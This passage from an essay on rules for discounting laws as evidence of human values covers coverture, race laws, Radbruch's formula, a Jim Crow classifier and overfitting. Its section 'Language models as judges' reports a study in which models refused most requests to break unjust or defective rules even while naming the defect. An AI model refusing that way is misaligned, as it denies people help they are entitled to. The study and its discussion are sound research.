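|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 73% |
| 30% | 64% |
| 50% or more | 60% |

Once half the ports copy the leader, the other 50 add almost nothing to what the leader knew. Respect for tradition can itself cause such copying. In the Burkean paradox, which Sunstein credits to the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, people who follow a custom because they assume their ancestors had good reasons add no independent judgment in its favor.

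Voters can also make the same mistakes without copying each other, because they rely on the same evidence or share the same assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the theorem that accounts for this, in which a very large group is only as reliable as the circumstances its members share. If those circumstances mislead people 30% of the time and help them otherwise, adding voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 70%.

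If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. When *p*, each voter's chance of being right, is 0.4, the majority among 51 voters is right only about 7% of the time. Condorcet thought that only prejudice could make people do worse than chance. Sunstein notes the irony that Burke used "prejudice" as praise, for wisdom that needs no reflection.

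A legislature's 60% chance of being right also needs interpreting. *On Legal Interpretations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* accepts the mathematics but argues that its legal meaning depends on the model of probability behind that figure. Nobody can look up the share of past laws that fitted what people wanted, so the 60% here is an assumption.

### What a wife could not do

The English jurist William Blackstone gave the most influential description of coverture in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. He wrote that a woman's "very being or legal existence" was suspended during marriage, or at least absorbed into her husband's.

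A wife's money, furniture and other movable property became her husband's outright, as did her wages. She kept title to her land, but he took the rents and profits while the marriage lasted. She generally could not make a binding contract, and a deed she signed was usually void or voidable. If someone injured her, she could sue only with her husband's agreement and in his name as well as her own. Spouses could not contract with each other, because the law would have treated this as the husband contracting with himself.

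In return, the husband had to provide her with necessities and pay the debts she brought to the marriage. Blackstone wrote that older law had let a husband beat his wife moderately, as he might a servant or child. Blackstone added that this power had been in doubt since the reign of Charles II, although courts still let a husband confine his wife for gross misbehavior. He concluded that most of a wife's legal disabilities were "intended for her protection and benefit".

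Practice was less uniform than this. The University of Wisconsin's *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture, 1765* warns against taking one writer's generalizations as a full account. English church courts, for example, treated husband and wife as two people and let the wife sue alone. Rich families could use trusts and marriage settlements to keep a daughter's property out of her husband's control.

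Those settlements were good evidence against coverture, and anyone in 1800 could have known about them. Many fathers who could afford it paid lawyers to protect their daughters from the ordinary rule, so even those who accepted coverture in their own marriages did not fully support it.

### One source, copied many times

In 1838 the United States had 26 states, and all except Louisiana had inherited coverture from English law. The ubiquity weight was therefore 25/26, or 0.96. The age weight was 0.73, even counting only from 1765, when Blackstone published his first volume. At the usual threshold of 0.4, neither version flags coverture.

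The 25 states did not make 25 separate judgments, because colonists had brought English law with them and most states kept it after independence. The National Constitution Center's introduction to Blackstone says that his account gave wives fewer powers than earlier practice had. American treatise writers copied whole sections of it, and his version passed from their books into state law. Edmund Pendleton proposed basing a complete revision of Virginia's laws on Blackstone. Beard (1946) reports in *Woman as a Force in History* that the plan failed by a single vote. Thomas Jefferson opposed it, partly because every word of Blackstone would have been litigated.

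British settlers also took coverture to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This is close to universal copying in the model of the 51 ports, so the long list of places with coverture provides little more evidence for the rule than England's judgment alone.

An analyst could try to fix this by counting legal traditions instead of jurisdictions. English common law gave a wife's movable property to her husband, while Islamic law let her keep it. Louisiana's law, which came from French and Spanish sources, allowed a wife to own property but usually left her husband in charge of much of it. One of these three traditions had the English rule, which gives it a weight of 0.33, so the ubiquity rule would flag it.

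But if the question is whether husbands should have authority over their wives, the weight rises to 1, because all three traditions supported that authority. Sunstein identifies the same difficulty in constitutional law, where it is often unclear which proposition a tradition supports.

Counting separate traditions would not help if their judgments all shared the same bias, as they probably did here. Nearly all the judges, legislators and treatise writers were men, and the rule gave husbands control of their wives' property. The people it harmed could not vote or sit as judges. Sunstein argues similarly about slavery and sex discrimination that the number of people who lived under a practice does not count in its favor if some people imposed it on others by law.

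### How coverture ended

The property rules of coverture took decades to repeal.

| Year | Place | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1839 | Mississippi | Wives could own property in their own names |
| 1844 | Maine | Wives could own separate property |
| 1848 | New York | Wives kept the property they brought to a marriage |
| 1870 | England | Wives kept their wages and some inheritances |
| 1882 | England | Wives kept all their property and could sue alone |

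Mississippi's act was a limited reform. Much of it concerned enslaved people, whose labor the husband still controlled. This may be why Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, name Maine as the first state to let wives own separate property. By the end of the century, every state gave wives some protection for their property or earnings.

Related rules lasted much longer. Until 1980, Louisiana law made a husband "head and master" of the couple's shared property. In the 1970s Joan Feenstra accused her husband of molesting their daughter, and he mortgaged their home without her knowledge to pay his defense lawyer. The Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional in *Kirchberg v. Feenstra* (1981). Louisiana's rule came from civil law and was not strictly coverture, but it put wives in a similar position.

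The tradition rule also flags the reforms. When Mississippi passed its act, it was the only one of the 26 states with such a law, so the ubiquity weight was 0.04 and the age weight was 0. Any reform is new and rare at first, so the rule would have treated Pennsylvania's gradual abolition of slavery in 1780 and Wyoming's grant of votes to women in 1869 much the same way, giving them full weight only after most other places had followed.

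Suspicion of novelty also helps with the Nuremberg race laws. Germany had allowed marriages between Jews and Christians for sixty years before the Blood Law, and hardly any other country had a comparable ban, so both versions correctly flag the law.

Sunstein suggests that even people who respect tradition on democratic grounds may have to set it aside when a democratic public clearly rejects it. This exception would protect the married women's property acts but not the Blood Law, because the Reichstag of 1935 was not democratic. However, it would do so by applying the open-competition test, and it would not flag coverture itself.

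### Why men voted for the reforms

Only men could vote for the legislatures that passed these acts, even though the acts took power away from husbands. Doepke and Tertilt built a mathematical model to explain why men would give up this power. In the model, a wife's legal rights determine her bargaining power at home, and mothers care more than fathers about their children's welfare. A man wants his own wife to have no rights, but he wants his daughters to have rights against their husbands. He also wants other men's wives to have rights, because those women will educate the people his children marry.

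When education brings little return, men in the model prefer to keep all the power. As the return rises, couples have fewer children and educate them more. Past a certain point, men gain more from other women's rights than they lose by giving rights to their own wives, so they vote for reform.

The broad trends fit this explanation. Between 1800 and 1900, the average number of children per American woman fell from almost seven to about 3.5. In England, the share of children aged five to fourteen who attended school rose from under 10% in 1850 to about 70% by 1900. Doepke and Tertilt also found that the share of London *Times* articles on women's rights that mentioned education rose from 23% in 1840–1869 to 41% in 1870–1899, although they warn that many of these articles made no argument either way.

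Fernández's *Women's Rights and Development* (2009) also starts from the conflict between men's interests as husbands and as fathers. Her model predicts that reform comes sooner where fertility is falling and later where the law already treats women better. She tested it on the dates when American states gave wives property and earnings rights between 1850 and 1920. Doepke and Tertilt report that she found stronger rights in states with lower fertility, as both models predict. Household wealth no longer had a statistically significant effect once her analysis included fertility.

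This evidence shows a correlation, and other changes that accompanied falling fertility may have mattered more. Two findings count against one rival explanation, that wives gained rights because they were taking paid jobs. Only about 5% of married American women were in the labor force as late as 1920, and another study that Doepke and Tertilt cite found that women's participation was higher in states without the reforms.

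If these models are right, coverture's age is poor evidence that it was wise. In both, it lasted while it suited the men who could change it, and they changed it when their interests shifted. Wives' views had no effect on the vote. A follower of Hayek might answer that coverture suited a farming society and gave way once conditions changed, but its survival would still show only that men preferred it.

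### Bans on interracial marriage

English law had no ban on interracial marriage, so the American bans can't have been copied from it. Colonial assemblies wrote their own, including Virginia's in 1691. About 30 of the 48 states had a ban in 1935. The ubiquity weight is therefore about 0.63, and the age weight for Virginia's ban is 1, so the tradition rule misses these laws too.

States borrowed wording and arguments from one another, but many also debated the question and declined to adopt a ban or repealed one. This is closer to the independent judgment the jury theorem requires. The larger problem was a shared prejudice. Sunstein uses a tradition of forbidding racial intermarriage to illustrate how systematic bias can make the number of a tradition's supporters worthless as evidence.

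Like the Separate Car Act, the bans probably reflected what most white people wanted. As late as 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people.

The score also depends on which jurisdictions count as comparable, because the bans were common among American states but rare among countries. The legal historian James Whitman, in *Hitler's American Model* (2017), shows that this rarity is one reason Nazi lawyers studied the American bans. In June 1934, officials planning a new German criminal code discussed American race law at length, including statutes that criminalized mixed marriage. Whitman argues that the American example interested and encouraged them, but not that it caused the Nuremberg laws. Germany had its own precedents, including bans in its African colonies before the First World War.

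An analyst counting countries with such bans at the end of 1935 would have had to add Germany. But German lawyers had studied the American statutes, so Germany's ban would not have been independent evidence in favor of them.

### Treating age as a warning

Guido Calabresi, then a law professor at Yale, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a law's age in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982). Legislatures find it easier to leave an old statute alone than to repeal it, so a law can survive long after it has lost the support needed to pass again. Calabresi considered letting courts revise or retire such statutes, much as they update their own precedents, while leaving legislatures free to pass them again.

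A simple obsolescence rule halves a law's weight every 50 years:

*w* = 0.5^(*y* / 50).

A law's weight falls below the threshold of 0.4 after about 66 years. Every new law starts with a weight of 1, so the rule can't flag a law on the day it passes. It would have given full weight to the Fugitive Slave Act and the Nuremberg laws when they were adopted.

It also flags coverture late. Coverture has no enactment date, but Virginia deliberately kept English common law in 1776. With that year as the starting point, coverture's weight drops below 0.4 in 1842, three years after Mississippi's reform. Starting from the Middle Ages would flag coverture much sooner, but would also flag the rest of the old common law.

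Lawmakers can reset a rule's age by passing it again. Virginia replaced its ban on interracial marriage with a stricter one in 1924. The new law still had a weight of 0.55 when the Supreme Court struck it down in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967).

Good laws can also be old. Habeas corpus lets prisoners make their jailers justify their detention to a judge. England's Habeas Corpus Act dates from 1679, so the obsolescence rule would have flagged it from 1745 onward, and its weight today would be below 0.01. The Thirteenth Amendment would have fallen below the threshold in the early 1930s.

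Calabresi would not have made these mistakes, because he never treated age alone as sufficient. He wanted courts to ask whether a statute still fitted the surrounding law and probably still had majority support. Habeas corpus would easily pass this test, but coverture would also have passed it in 1830, when wives could not vote or sit on juries and the rest of the law was largely consistent with it. Its conflict with other laws became obvious only after legislatures had begun the reforms.

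### Adding dissent

Taking account of dissent from the people a law burdens could improve both rules. In July 1848, about 300 people attended a women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York. A hundred of them, 68 women and 32 men, signed a declaration that called a married woman "civilly dead" in the eyes of the law. It objected that husbands had taken wives' property and even their wages. The signers had no part in making the rule, so they were less likely to share the lawmakers' bias.

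An analyst might amend the tradition rule by halving the weight of any law whose burdened group had publicly asked for change. Coverture's weight in 1838 would then fall from 0.96 to 0.48, still above the threshold. The analyst might also amend the obsolescence rule to discount an old law only if the people it burdened had objected. This helps more because it distinguishes coverture from habeas corpus, which prisoners have relied on for centuries. Someone would still have to decide whose complaints count, since governments have often suspended the writ when they found it inconvenient.

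Timing is a bigger problem. New York passed its first married women's property act in April 1848, three months before the Seneca Falls convention. People had protested earlier, but coverture itself made protest difficult, because a wife had no money of her own and depended on the man whose powers she wanted to limit. Sunstein adds that fear for their reputations can stop people from challenging a practice they privately dislike. In 1836 Ernestine Rose, a Polish-born reformer, went door to door in New York with a petition for married women's property rights and collected five signatures after months of work.

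## Rules that judge the content of a law

A content rule discounts a law for what it does to people, regardless of who made it or how many people complained. An observer in 1836 would have learned little about what was wrong with coverture from the five signatures on Ernestine Rose's petition, but could have read in Blackstone that a husband took his wife's wages.

A rule that discounts laws for unjust content looks circular. An analyst reads law to learn what people value, and has less to learn from it if they already know which laws are unjust. A defender of the rule can answer by using a minimal standard that discounts only the worst laws and keeps the rest as evidence. That helps only if someone can state the standard before knowing which laws later generations will reject.

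### Radbruch's formula

Gustav Radbruch, the former German justice minister, proposed the best-known minimal standard in 1946, in an essay translated as *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (Radbruch 2006). He wanted to know what courts should do with statutes from the Nazi years. His formula has two parts:

1. A properly enacted statute prevails even if it is unjust, unless its conflict with justice becomes intolerable.
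2. If lawmakers did not even attempt justice, and deliberately betrayed equality, the statute is not law at all.

Radbruch admitted that nobody could draw a sharp line between tolerable and intolerable injustice, but he thought a deliberate denial of equality was easy to identify. His examples included laws that treated people as subhuman and laws that threatened death for minor and serious offenses alike.

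Radbruch set a high threshold because even a flawed statute lets people know what the law requires of them, which he considered part of justice. He also wanted only higher courts or legislatures to invalidate statutes, not every judge who disliked one. A discounting rule can use a lower threshold, because it only reduces a law's weight as evidence and leaves the law in force. The Quay Trading Act favors guild members over outsiders, as many licensing laws do, so it keeps a weight of 1 under Radbruch's threshold.

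Courts have used the same reasoning. In November 1945, before Radbruch's essay appeared, a court in Wiesbaden held that statutes forfeiting Jews' property to the state had been void from the start. In 1968, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a November 1941 decree that took German nationality from Jews living abroad. The Nazi government had issued it under the Reich Citizenship Law, one of the two Nuremberg race laws. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), the German parliament's research service, describes the decree as a change from revoking citizenship individually to revoking it collectively and automatically.

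The case concerned a Jewish lawyer who had emigrated to Amsterdam shortly before the war. The Germans deported him in 1942, and he presumably died. The court held that he had never lost his citizenship, because the decree was so intolerably unjust that it was void from the beginning. The ruling came 27 years after the decree, so it supports the answer key but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the verdict.

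### Whether the formula could have worked in 1935

When the Nuremberg laws passed, anyone could have found the evidence for flagging them by comparing the Reich Citizenship Law with Article 109 of the Weimar constitution. Article 109 made all Germans equal before the law. The Reich Citizenship Law denied Jews full political rights but continued to treat them as German nationals, so Article 109 still covered them.

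There was also public evidence that the inequality was deliberate. In 1932 a court sentenced five Nazi storm troopers to death for murdering a Communist. Radbruch cites the response of Alfred Rosenberg, a leading Nazi ideologue, who argued in the party newspaper that people are not all alike, and neither are murders.

An observer in 1935 would still have had to take sides in a legal dispute over Article 109. Many Weimar lawyers, including Gerhard Anschütz, thought it only required officials and judges to apply each statute evenly, whatever the statute said. The jurist Gerhard Leibholz had argued in 1925 that it also stopped the legislature from drawing arbitrary distinctions, and the Nuremberg laws clearly fail on that reading.

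A more serious problem is that the formula did not exist when the Nazis made their laws. In 1932 Radbruch had still argued that judges must apply even unjust statutes. He developed the formula after seeing what Nazi law had done, so its success on Nazi law is not a fair test, and neither is the repaired coercion rule's success on the Reconstruction Amendments.

Older laws are a fairer test, and they give mixed results. In 1850 an analyst could have flagged the Fugitive Slave Act using the Declaration of Independence's principle that all men are created equal. Abolitionists made this argument. But John C. Calhoun had told the Senate in 1848 that this claim was false, so the analyst would have been relying on a principle that slaveholders openly rejected.

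Coverture also fails an equality test if wives count as their husbands' equals. But the Fourteenth Amendment also fails if the test is applied as strictly. Its second section reduced a state's seats in Congress for denying the vote to men, but not for denying it to women. The distinction was deliberate, since suffragists had objected to the word "male" while Congress was debating the text.

### A floor of human rights

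Kolt and colleagues raise the human rights in international law as a possible minimum standard for the laws an AI obeys. A discounting rule could use the same standard and give a low weight to any law that clearly violates those rights. This standard would be more specific than "intolerable injustice", and an AI system would not have to invent it.

In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the convictions of two East German border guards who had shot a man fleeing to West Berlin in 1984. The court considered Radbruch's formula hard to apply because it could not equate killings at the border with Nazi mass murder. It found more concrete standards in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which East Germany had ratified.

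Almost all the historical laws in the test are older than these instruments. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, a convention against racial discrimination in 1965, the Covenant in 1966 and a convention on discrimination against women in 1979. The table compares several laws with the Universal Declaration and adds a South African law from 1949.

| Law | Conflicting right in the Declaration | Timing |
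|---|---|---|
| Coverture | Equal rights in marriage | Reforms began 109 years earlier |
| Fugitive Slave Act, 1850 | Freedom from slavery | 98 years earlier |
| Separate Car Act, 1890 | Equal protection against discrimination | 58 years earlier |
| Nuremberg Blood Law, 1935 | Marriage without limits based on race | 13 years earlier |
| South African ban on mixed marriages, 1949 | Marriage without limits based on race | The next year |
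| Louisiana ban on interracial sports, 1956 | Equal protection against discrimination | 8 years later |

The Declaration flags all six laws, but only the last two results are free of hindsight. It was written with the Nuremberg laws in mind, to prevent anything similar, so flagging them shows little about whether it could identify a bad law in advance. The Reconstruction Amendments and National Prohibition also predate the Declaration, so they don't test it fairly either.

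One regional agreement, a German-Polish convention of 1922, already protected minorities in Upper Silesia. In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish warehouse worker who had lost his job there, petitioned the League of Nations, and Germany had to suspend its anti-Jewish laws in the region. The Nuremberg laws did not apply in German Upper Silesia until the convention expired in July 1937. An observer in 1935 could therefore have judged those laws by an international standard that the German government was reluctantly obeying in one part of the country.

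### A classifier for Jim Crow laws

Applying a content rule to a whole statute book takes a lot of reading. On the Books, a project at the University of North Carolina's libraries, trained a machine-learning model to do much of it. The team scanned the state's session laws from 1866 to 1967 and split them into sections. According to the project's *The Laws in Context*, the legislature passed more than 297,000 pieces of legislation between 1865 and 1967.

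The model learned from laws that people had already labeled, the 1,785 examples in the *On the Books Training Set*. Some came from the civil rights lawyer Pauli Murray's *States' Laws on Race and Color* (1951) and some from a book by the legal scholar Richard Paschal. The historian William Sturkey and the researcher Kimber Thomas labeled others. Sturkey explained in UNC University Libraries' *University Libraries project uses machine learning to identify racist language* that they looked for anything that required racial segregation or stratification.

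On the Books' *Project Outcomes* reports 1,939 Jim Crow laws, about twice the project's earlier count. An attorney checked every law the model flagged and rejected 19% of them. If all 1,939 confirmed laws came from the model, it wrongly flagged about 450 others, or roughly 0.15% of the state's legislation. This suggests that a content rule would rarely discount ordinary laws such as drainage acts. But the 19% figure doesn't show how many Jim Crow laws the model missed.

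According to the project, the model could detect only explicit racial language, and scholars may disagree about which laws count as Jim Crow. Scanning errors also garbled about one word in six, although most pages remained readable.

Some of the labels would be wrong for a discounting rule. The published training data for *On the Books* label a 1947 act as Jim Crow, though it let members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians hold and inherit property like other citizens. That entry comes from Murray's book, which covered every kind of law about race. AAIHS's *On the Books* notes that Murray's book included Minnesota's 1857 ban on slavery.

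The labels also depend largely on hindsight. Sturkey, Thomas and Paschal knew what segregation had done and how the country later judged it. Murray is a partial exception because the book appeared while many of the laws were still in force. The project therefore shows that a machine can recognize laws similar to ones experts have already condemned, but not that it could have predicted the condemnation.

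A test of foresight would need labels that predate the law being judged. For example, an analyst could train a model only on slave codes and Black Codes that legislatures had repealed by 1880, then see whether it flags North Carolina's railway segregation act of 1899. Even if the model flagged the act, this would be only modest evidence of foresight, because the analyst would have chosen the training laws knowing what happened later.

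### Neutral wording

Content rules tend to miss discrimination that lawmakers have kept out of the text. In 1900 North Carolina's voters approved a constitutional amendment that required new voters to read and write a section of the constitution and to pay a poll tax. Neither requirement mentioned race. The Fugitive Slave Act didn't mention race either. It referred to people "held to service or labor", so a classifier that looks for racial terms could easily miss it.

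A careful human reader could have done better with the North Carolina amendment. Like Louisiana's constitution of 1898, it had a grandfather clause, whose cutoff date of 1 January 1867 makes little sense except as a way to exempt white men from the literacy test. Democrats had also campaigned for the amendment openly as a means to white supremacy.

The exemption ended in 1908, but the literacy test remained, and its text looked harmless on its own. In *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959), the United States Supreme Court unanimously upheld North Carolina's test as neutral on its face. States outside the South had literacy tests too, so flagging all of them would not isolate the Southern ones. The analyst needs evidence from outside the text about purpose or likely effects.

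A later project on Virginia's laws had the same difficulty. Modeling Racial Caste System's *From Books to Images to Laws to Sentences* describes a corpus of more than 730,000 sentences from 1865 to 1968 and a training set of 1,383. The best model was 93% accurate. If its 7% error rate held across the corpus, it would misclassify about 51,000 sentences. The researchers also found that indirect terms such as "qualified voter" became more common over time. A rule that searches for open discrimination could therefore give a state's laws more weight as its legislators became more careful with their wording.

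A law's stated purpose is no more reliable. North Carolina's 1899 railway segregation law was called "An act to promote the comfort of travellers on railroad trains".

### Laws that name a group to help it

The opposite error is to flag a law merely because it singles out a group. Congress created the Freedmen's Bureau in March 1865 to provide food, clothing and other help to refugees and people freed from slavery, and extended it in July 1866 over President Johnson's veto. In an earlier veto, Johnson had complained that Congress had never bought homes for the millions of white people who worked for a living.

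A crude content rule would flag both acts for favoring one class of people, as Johnson did. A keyword search might also flag the 1866 act's promise of equal civil rights because that clause mentions race and color. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2023 that "freedmen" was formally a race-neutral category, since many Black Americans had never been enslaved. His argument doesn't apply to an 1867 measure that gave $15,000 to help freed people and "destitute colored people" in Washington.

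A better rule distinguishes laws that push a group below others from laws that help it catch up. The 1965 convention against racial discrimination makes a similar distinction by permitting special measures for disadvantaged groups, provided the measures end once they have achieved their aims and don't create permanent separate rights.

Some laws are part of a discriminatory system but also help the people it discriminates against. In 1941 North Carolina authorized a vocational and teacher-training school for Native Americans in the east of the state, who had no such school. The act's preamble cited equal justice, but the school was part of a segregated system. The act is labeled Jim Crow in the training data. That label accurately describes the system, but the act also helped the students. An analyst would want to know whether Native American families had asked for the school or for admission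 to the existing ones.

### Language models as judges

Today's language models can detect context that a keyword search would miss, but that context doesn't reliably change their responses. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote prompts in which users asked for help breaking rules. Some rules were sound and served as controls. The others were defective, for example because they were unjust, came from an illegitimate authority, or warranted an exception in the user's case.

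The researchers tested 18 model configurations from seven families. The models refused to help in 75.4% of the 19,430 responses about defective rules or justified exceptions. Yet they discussed the problem in 57.5% of those responses, compared with 4.5% for the controls. Someone who inferred a model's view of a rule from its refusal would therefore often be wrong. A scorer should ask the model what is wrong with a law, without asking for help breaking it.

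If discussing the problem counted as a flag, the models would score 53 percentage points on the measure used for discounting rules. But a model could discuss a problem and still conclude that the rule was sound, and human reviewers found that the automated judge counted too many responses as discussing the problem. Historical statutes would probably be harder, because each prompt in this test included the facts that made the rule defective, and the researchers kept only cases in which a moderate observer would see the injustice immediately.

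Results also depend on the model. Models helped with between 7.7% and 58.0% of requests to break defective rules. Grok 4 helped most often, but it also helped users break sound rules in 33.5% of the control cases, so it was mainly more permissive rather than better at telling defective rules from sound ones. Anyone who uses a model as a scorer should test it on admired and ordinary laws as well as notorious ones.

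Any modern model may still judge old laws with hindsight. As with the models trained only on historical text, it is safer to ask for facts, such as whom a statute bars from testifying or marrying. The analyst can then compare the answers with a written standard chosen beforehand.

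## The rules compared, combined and checked for overfitting

Choosing a standard beforehand is just as important when comparing the rules with one another, because each rule has several versions, and an analyst who switched between them from law to law could make almost any rule look good.

### Eight rules on seven cases

The table uses one version of each rule: the open-competition test, the strict coercion rule, the formal version of franchise breadth, the affected-parties rule counting only burdens, the resistance forecast based on the affected region's legislators, the five-sign capture checklist, and the ubiquity version of the tradition rule. The content rule tests whether a law deliberately ranks some people below others. Everyone a law governs counts as a person, whatever their legal status at the time. The threshold is 0.4, and coverture is scored as of 1838.

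The marks are new applications of the rules, not published results, and a careful reader could disagree with several of them. "Disputed" means the result depends on a choice the rule leaves open.

| Rule | Fugitive Slave Act | Separate Car Act | Nuremberg laws | Coverture | Prohibition | Reconstruction Amendments | Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Passed: rival parties | Disputed: fraud and violence | Flagged: one party | Disputed: judge-made | Passed: rival parties | Disputed: South partly excluded | Passed: rival parties |
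| Coercion | Passed: free vote | Passed: free vote | Flagged: no opposition | Passed: no coerced vote | Disputed: electoral threats | Flagged: forced ratifications | Passed: free vote |
| Franchise breadth | Disputed: about 0.42 | Passed: 0.50 | Passed: almost all adults | Disputed: varies by state | Passed: about 0.5 | Disputed: varies by stage | Passed: most adults |
| Affected parties | Flagged: under 0.02 | Passed: Black men could vote | Disputed: votes without a choice | Flagged: wives had no vote | Passed: brewers and drinkers voted | Disputed: some ex-Confederates excluded | Passed: business owners voted |
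| Resistance | Flagged: 0.28 | Passed: 0.79 | Passed: no votes against | Passed: little open protest | Disputed: region unclear | Flagged: most of the South refused | Flagged: 0.05 |
| Capture | Disputed: three or four signs | Passed: railroads opposed it | Passed: little money at stake | Passed: no campaign | Passed: 0.4 to 0.6 | Passed: organized losers | Passed: organized losers |
| Tradition | Disputed: older law was weaker | Flagged: new and rare | Flagged: almost unique | Passed: 0.96 | Disputed: states or countries | Disputed: abolition common, equal voting rare | Passed: many similar state laws |
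| Content | Flagged: treats people as property | Disputed: promises equality | Flagged: ranks by ancestry | Flagged: wives below husbands | Passed: covers everyone | Disputed: favors men | Passed: bans discrimination |

Some of the disputed marks come from loose wording. The coercion rule covers threats to penalize lawmakers for voting no, which literally includes the Anti-Saloon League's threats to unseat them, though few people would call an ordinary election campaign coercion. The affected-parties rule is meant to flag laws like the Nuremberg laws, but its formula doesn't flag them. The formula divides Jewish voters' access to the ballot by everyone else's, and in November 1933 the two were nearly equal because both groups could choose only the Nazi list.

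Other results are close. In 1850 about 83% of the adults the Fugitive Slave Act governed were not Black, and roughly half of that 83% could vote, which gives a franchise weight of about 0.42. A small error in the census figures would change the result.

The obsolescence rule is missing because it passes all seven cases. Six were new when scored, and the seventh, coverture, counted from 1776, still had a weight of 0.42 in 1838.

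Each rule's score is the share of repudiated laws it flags minus the share of reforms it flags, excluding Prohibition and the disputed marks. The content rule scores highest, at 75 percentage points, because it flags three of the four repudiated laws and neither reform. The affected-parties and tradition rules each score 50. The resistance rule scores lowest, at minus 75, because it flags both reforms but only one repudiated law. The content rule's lead is the least trustworthy result in the table, since people wrote most modern standards of equality with slavery, segregation and Nazi law in mind.

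### Combining the rules

Combining rules could cancel out their errors but, as with the 51 ports, only if those errors are independent. Here they are not, because four of the eight rules rely on facts about who could vote or sit in the legislature, and a single gap in those facts can cause errors in all four.

The simplest combination flags a law if any rule flags it. This catches all four repudiated laws, but it also flags the Reconstruction Amendments and the Civil Rights Act, so it does no better than flagging everything. Requiring a majority of the rules to agree, at least five of eight, misses every repudiated law, because even the Nuremberg laws, which have the most flags, have only four.

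Between these two lies a range of thresholds. The last two columns count each disputed mark as a flag.

| Flags needed | Misses (of 4) | False alarms (of 2) | Misses, with disputed marks | False alarms, with disputed marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds misses. If only firm flags count, a threshold of three is the best compromise, catching the Fugitive Slave Act and the Nuremberg laws but neither reform. If disputed flags also count, however, the Reconstruction Amendments have seven, more than any repudiated law, and every threshold in the table catches them.

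A weighted sum allows some rules to matter more than others:

*w* = 1 − Σ *a*ᵢ*f*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the importance of rule *i*, the importances add up to 1, and *f*ᵢ is 1 for a flag, 0.5 for a disputed mark and 0 for a pass. If all eight rules are equally important, the Fugitive Slave Act, the Nuremberg laws and the Reconstruction Amendments all have a weight of 0.44. No threshold can separate the amendments from the two laws.

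Giving the rules unequal importance can separate the repudiated laws from the reforms. One such set of values gives the content and tradition rules 0.4 each, the affected-parties rule 0.2 and the other rules 0. The Nuremberg laws then have a weight of 0.1, the Fugitive Slave Act 0.2, the Separate Car Act and coverture 0.4 each, the Reconstruction Amendments 0.5 and the Civil Rights Act 1. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.45 flags all four repudiated laws and neither reform, which is a perfect score.

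The perfect score is almost meaningless, because the importances and the new threshold came from trying numbers on this table until they worked. Even if each rule's importance could only be none, single or double, there would be 6,561 combinations to try and only 64 ways to divide six laws into flagged and unflagged. The result is also fragile. If a scorer decided that the tradition rule clearly flags the Reconstruction Amendments, their weight would fall to 0.3 and the false alarm would return.

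### How easily a worthless rule looks good

Overfitting means adjusting a rule to the quirks of particular cases instead of to a pattern that holds more widely. It can happen even in good faith when someone makes many attempts at a rule and has few cases to test it on.

Like the twenty meaningless features in the earlier example, worthless rules can succeed by luck. If 50 of them guess at random on eight laws, each has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right, and the chance that at least one does so is

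1 − (1 − 1/256)⁵⁰ ≈ 18%.

The eight historical rules have about thirty versions, counting variants and repairs. If thirty rules classified the six labeled laws at random, at least one would get all six right about 38% of the time. Many of the versions resemble each other, so they amount to fewer than thirty independent attempts, but an analyst who also adjusts thresholds adds more attempts.

A perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy, even for a rule that nobody tuned. A rule with true accuracy *p* gets eight independent cases right with probability *p*⁸, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.69. Eight correct answers out of eight are therefore compatible, at the usual one-sided 95% level, with a true accuracy of only 69%. Showing at the same level that a rule is at least 95% accurate would take 59 correct answers in a row.

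Investors have the same problem with backtests, which are simulations of how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how quickly worthless strategies produce impressive ones. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the returns vary. If *N* independent strategies have no real value and an analyst tests them on *y* years of data, the best Sharpe ratio the analyst should expect to find is less than

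√(2 ln *N* / *y*).

The more precise version of the formula gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.57 for the best of ten worthless strategies on one year of data. Trying more than 45 strategies on five years of data, or more than seven on two years, almost guarantees finding one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.

Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They considered 8,800 combinations of the day to buy or sell, how long to hold, the loss at which to give up, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and by a standard test, the chance that it had no real merit was below 1%. In fact it had none, since the prices were random. The test was wrong because it didn't account for the thousands of other combinations they had tried.

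Bailey and colleagues argue that nobody can assess a backtest without knowing how many strategies the researcher tried, a number that researchers rarely report. A later paper by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016), *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, describes overfitting as a main suspected reason why strategies that look good on paper disappoint in practice. The lesson for law-discounting rules is to publish every version tried, including the ones that failed.

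The comparison with finance understates how long an overfitted discounting rule could go undetected. Markets produce new prices every day, so an overfitted trading strategy soon loses money and its owner finds out. A verdict on a new law can take decades, and the discounting rule could stay in use the whole time.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate rule will mostly flag the wrong laws if repudiated laws are rare. Suppose later generations repudiate 1% of laws, and a rule catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 laws, it flags 80 of the 100 repudiated ones and 990 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of its 1,070 flags, or about 7.5%, are correct.

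The same rule looks excellent on a list of famous cases because the mix of laws is different. If half the laws on the list were later repudiated, 89% of the rule's flags are correct.

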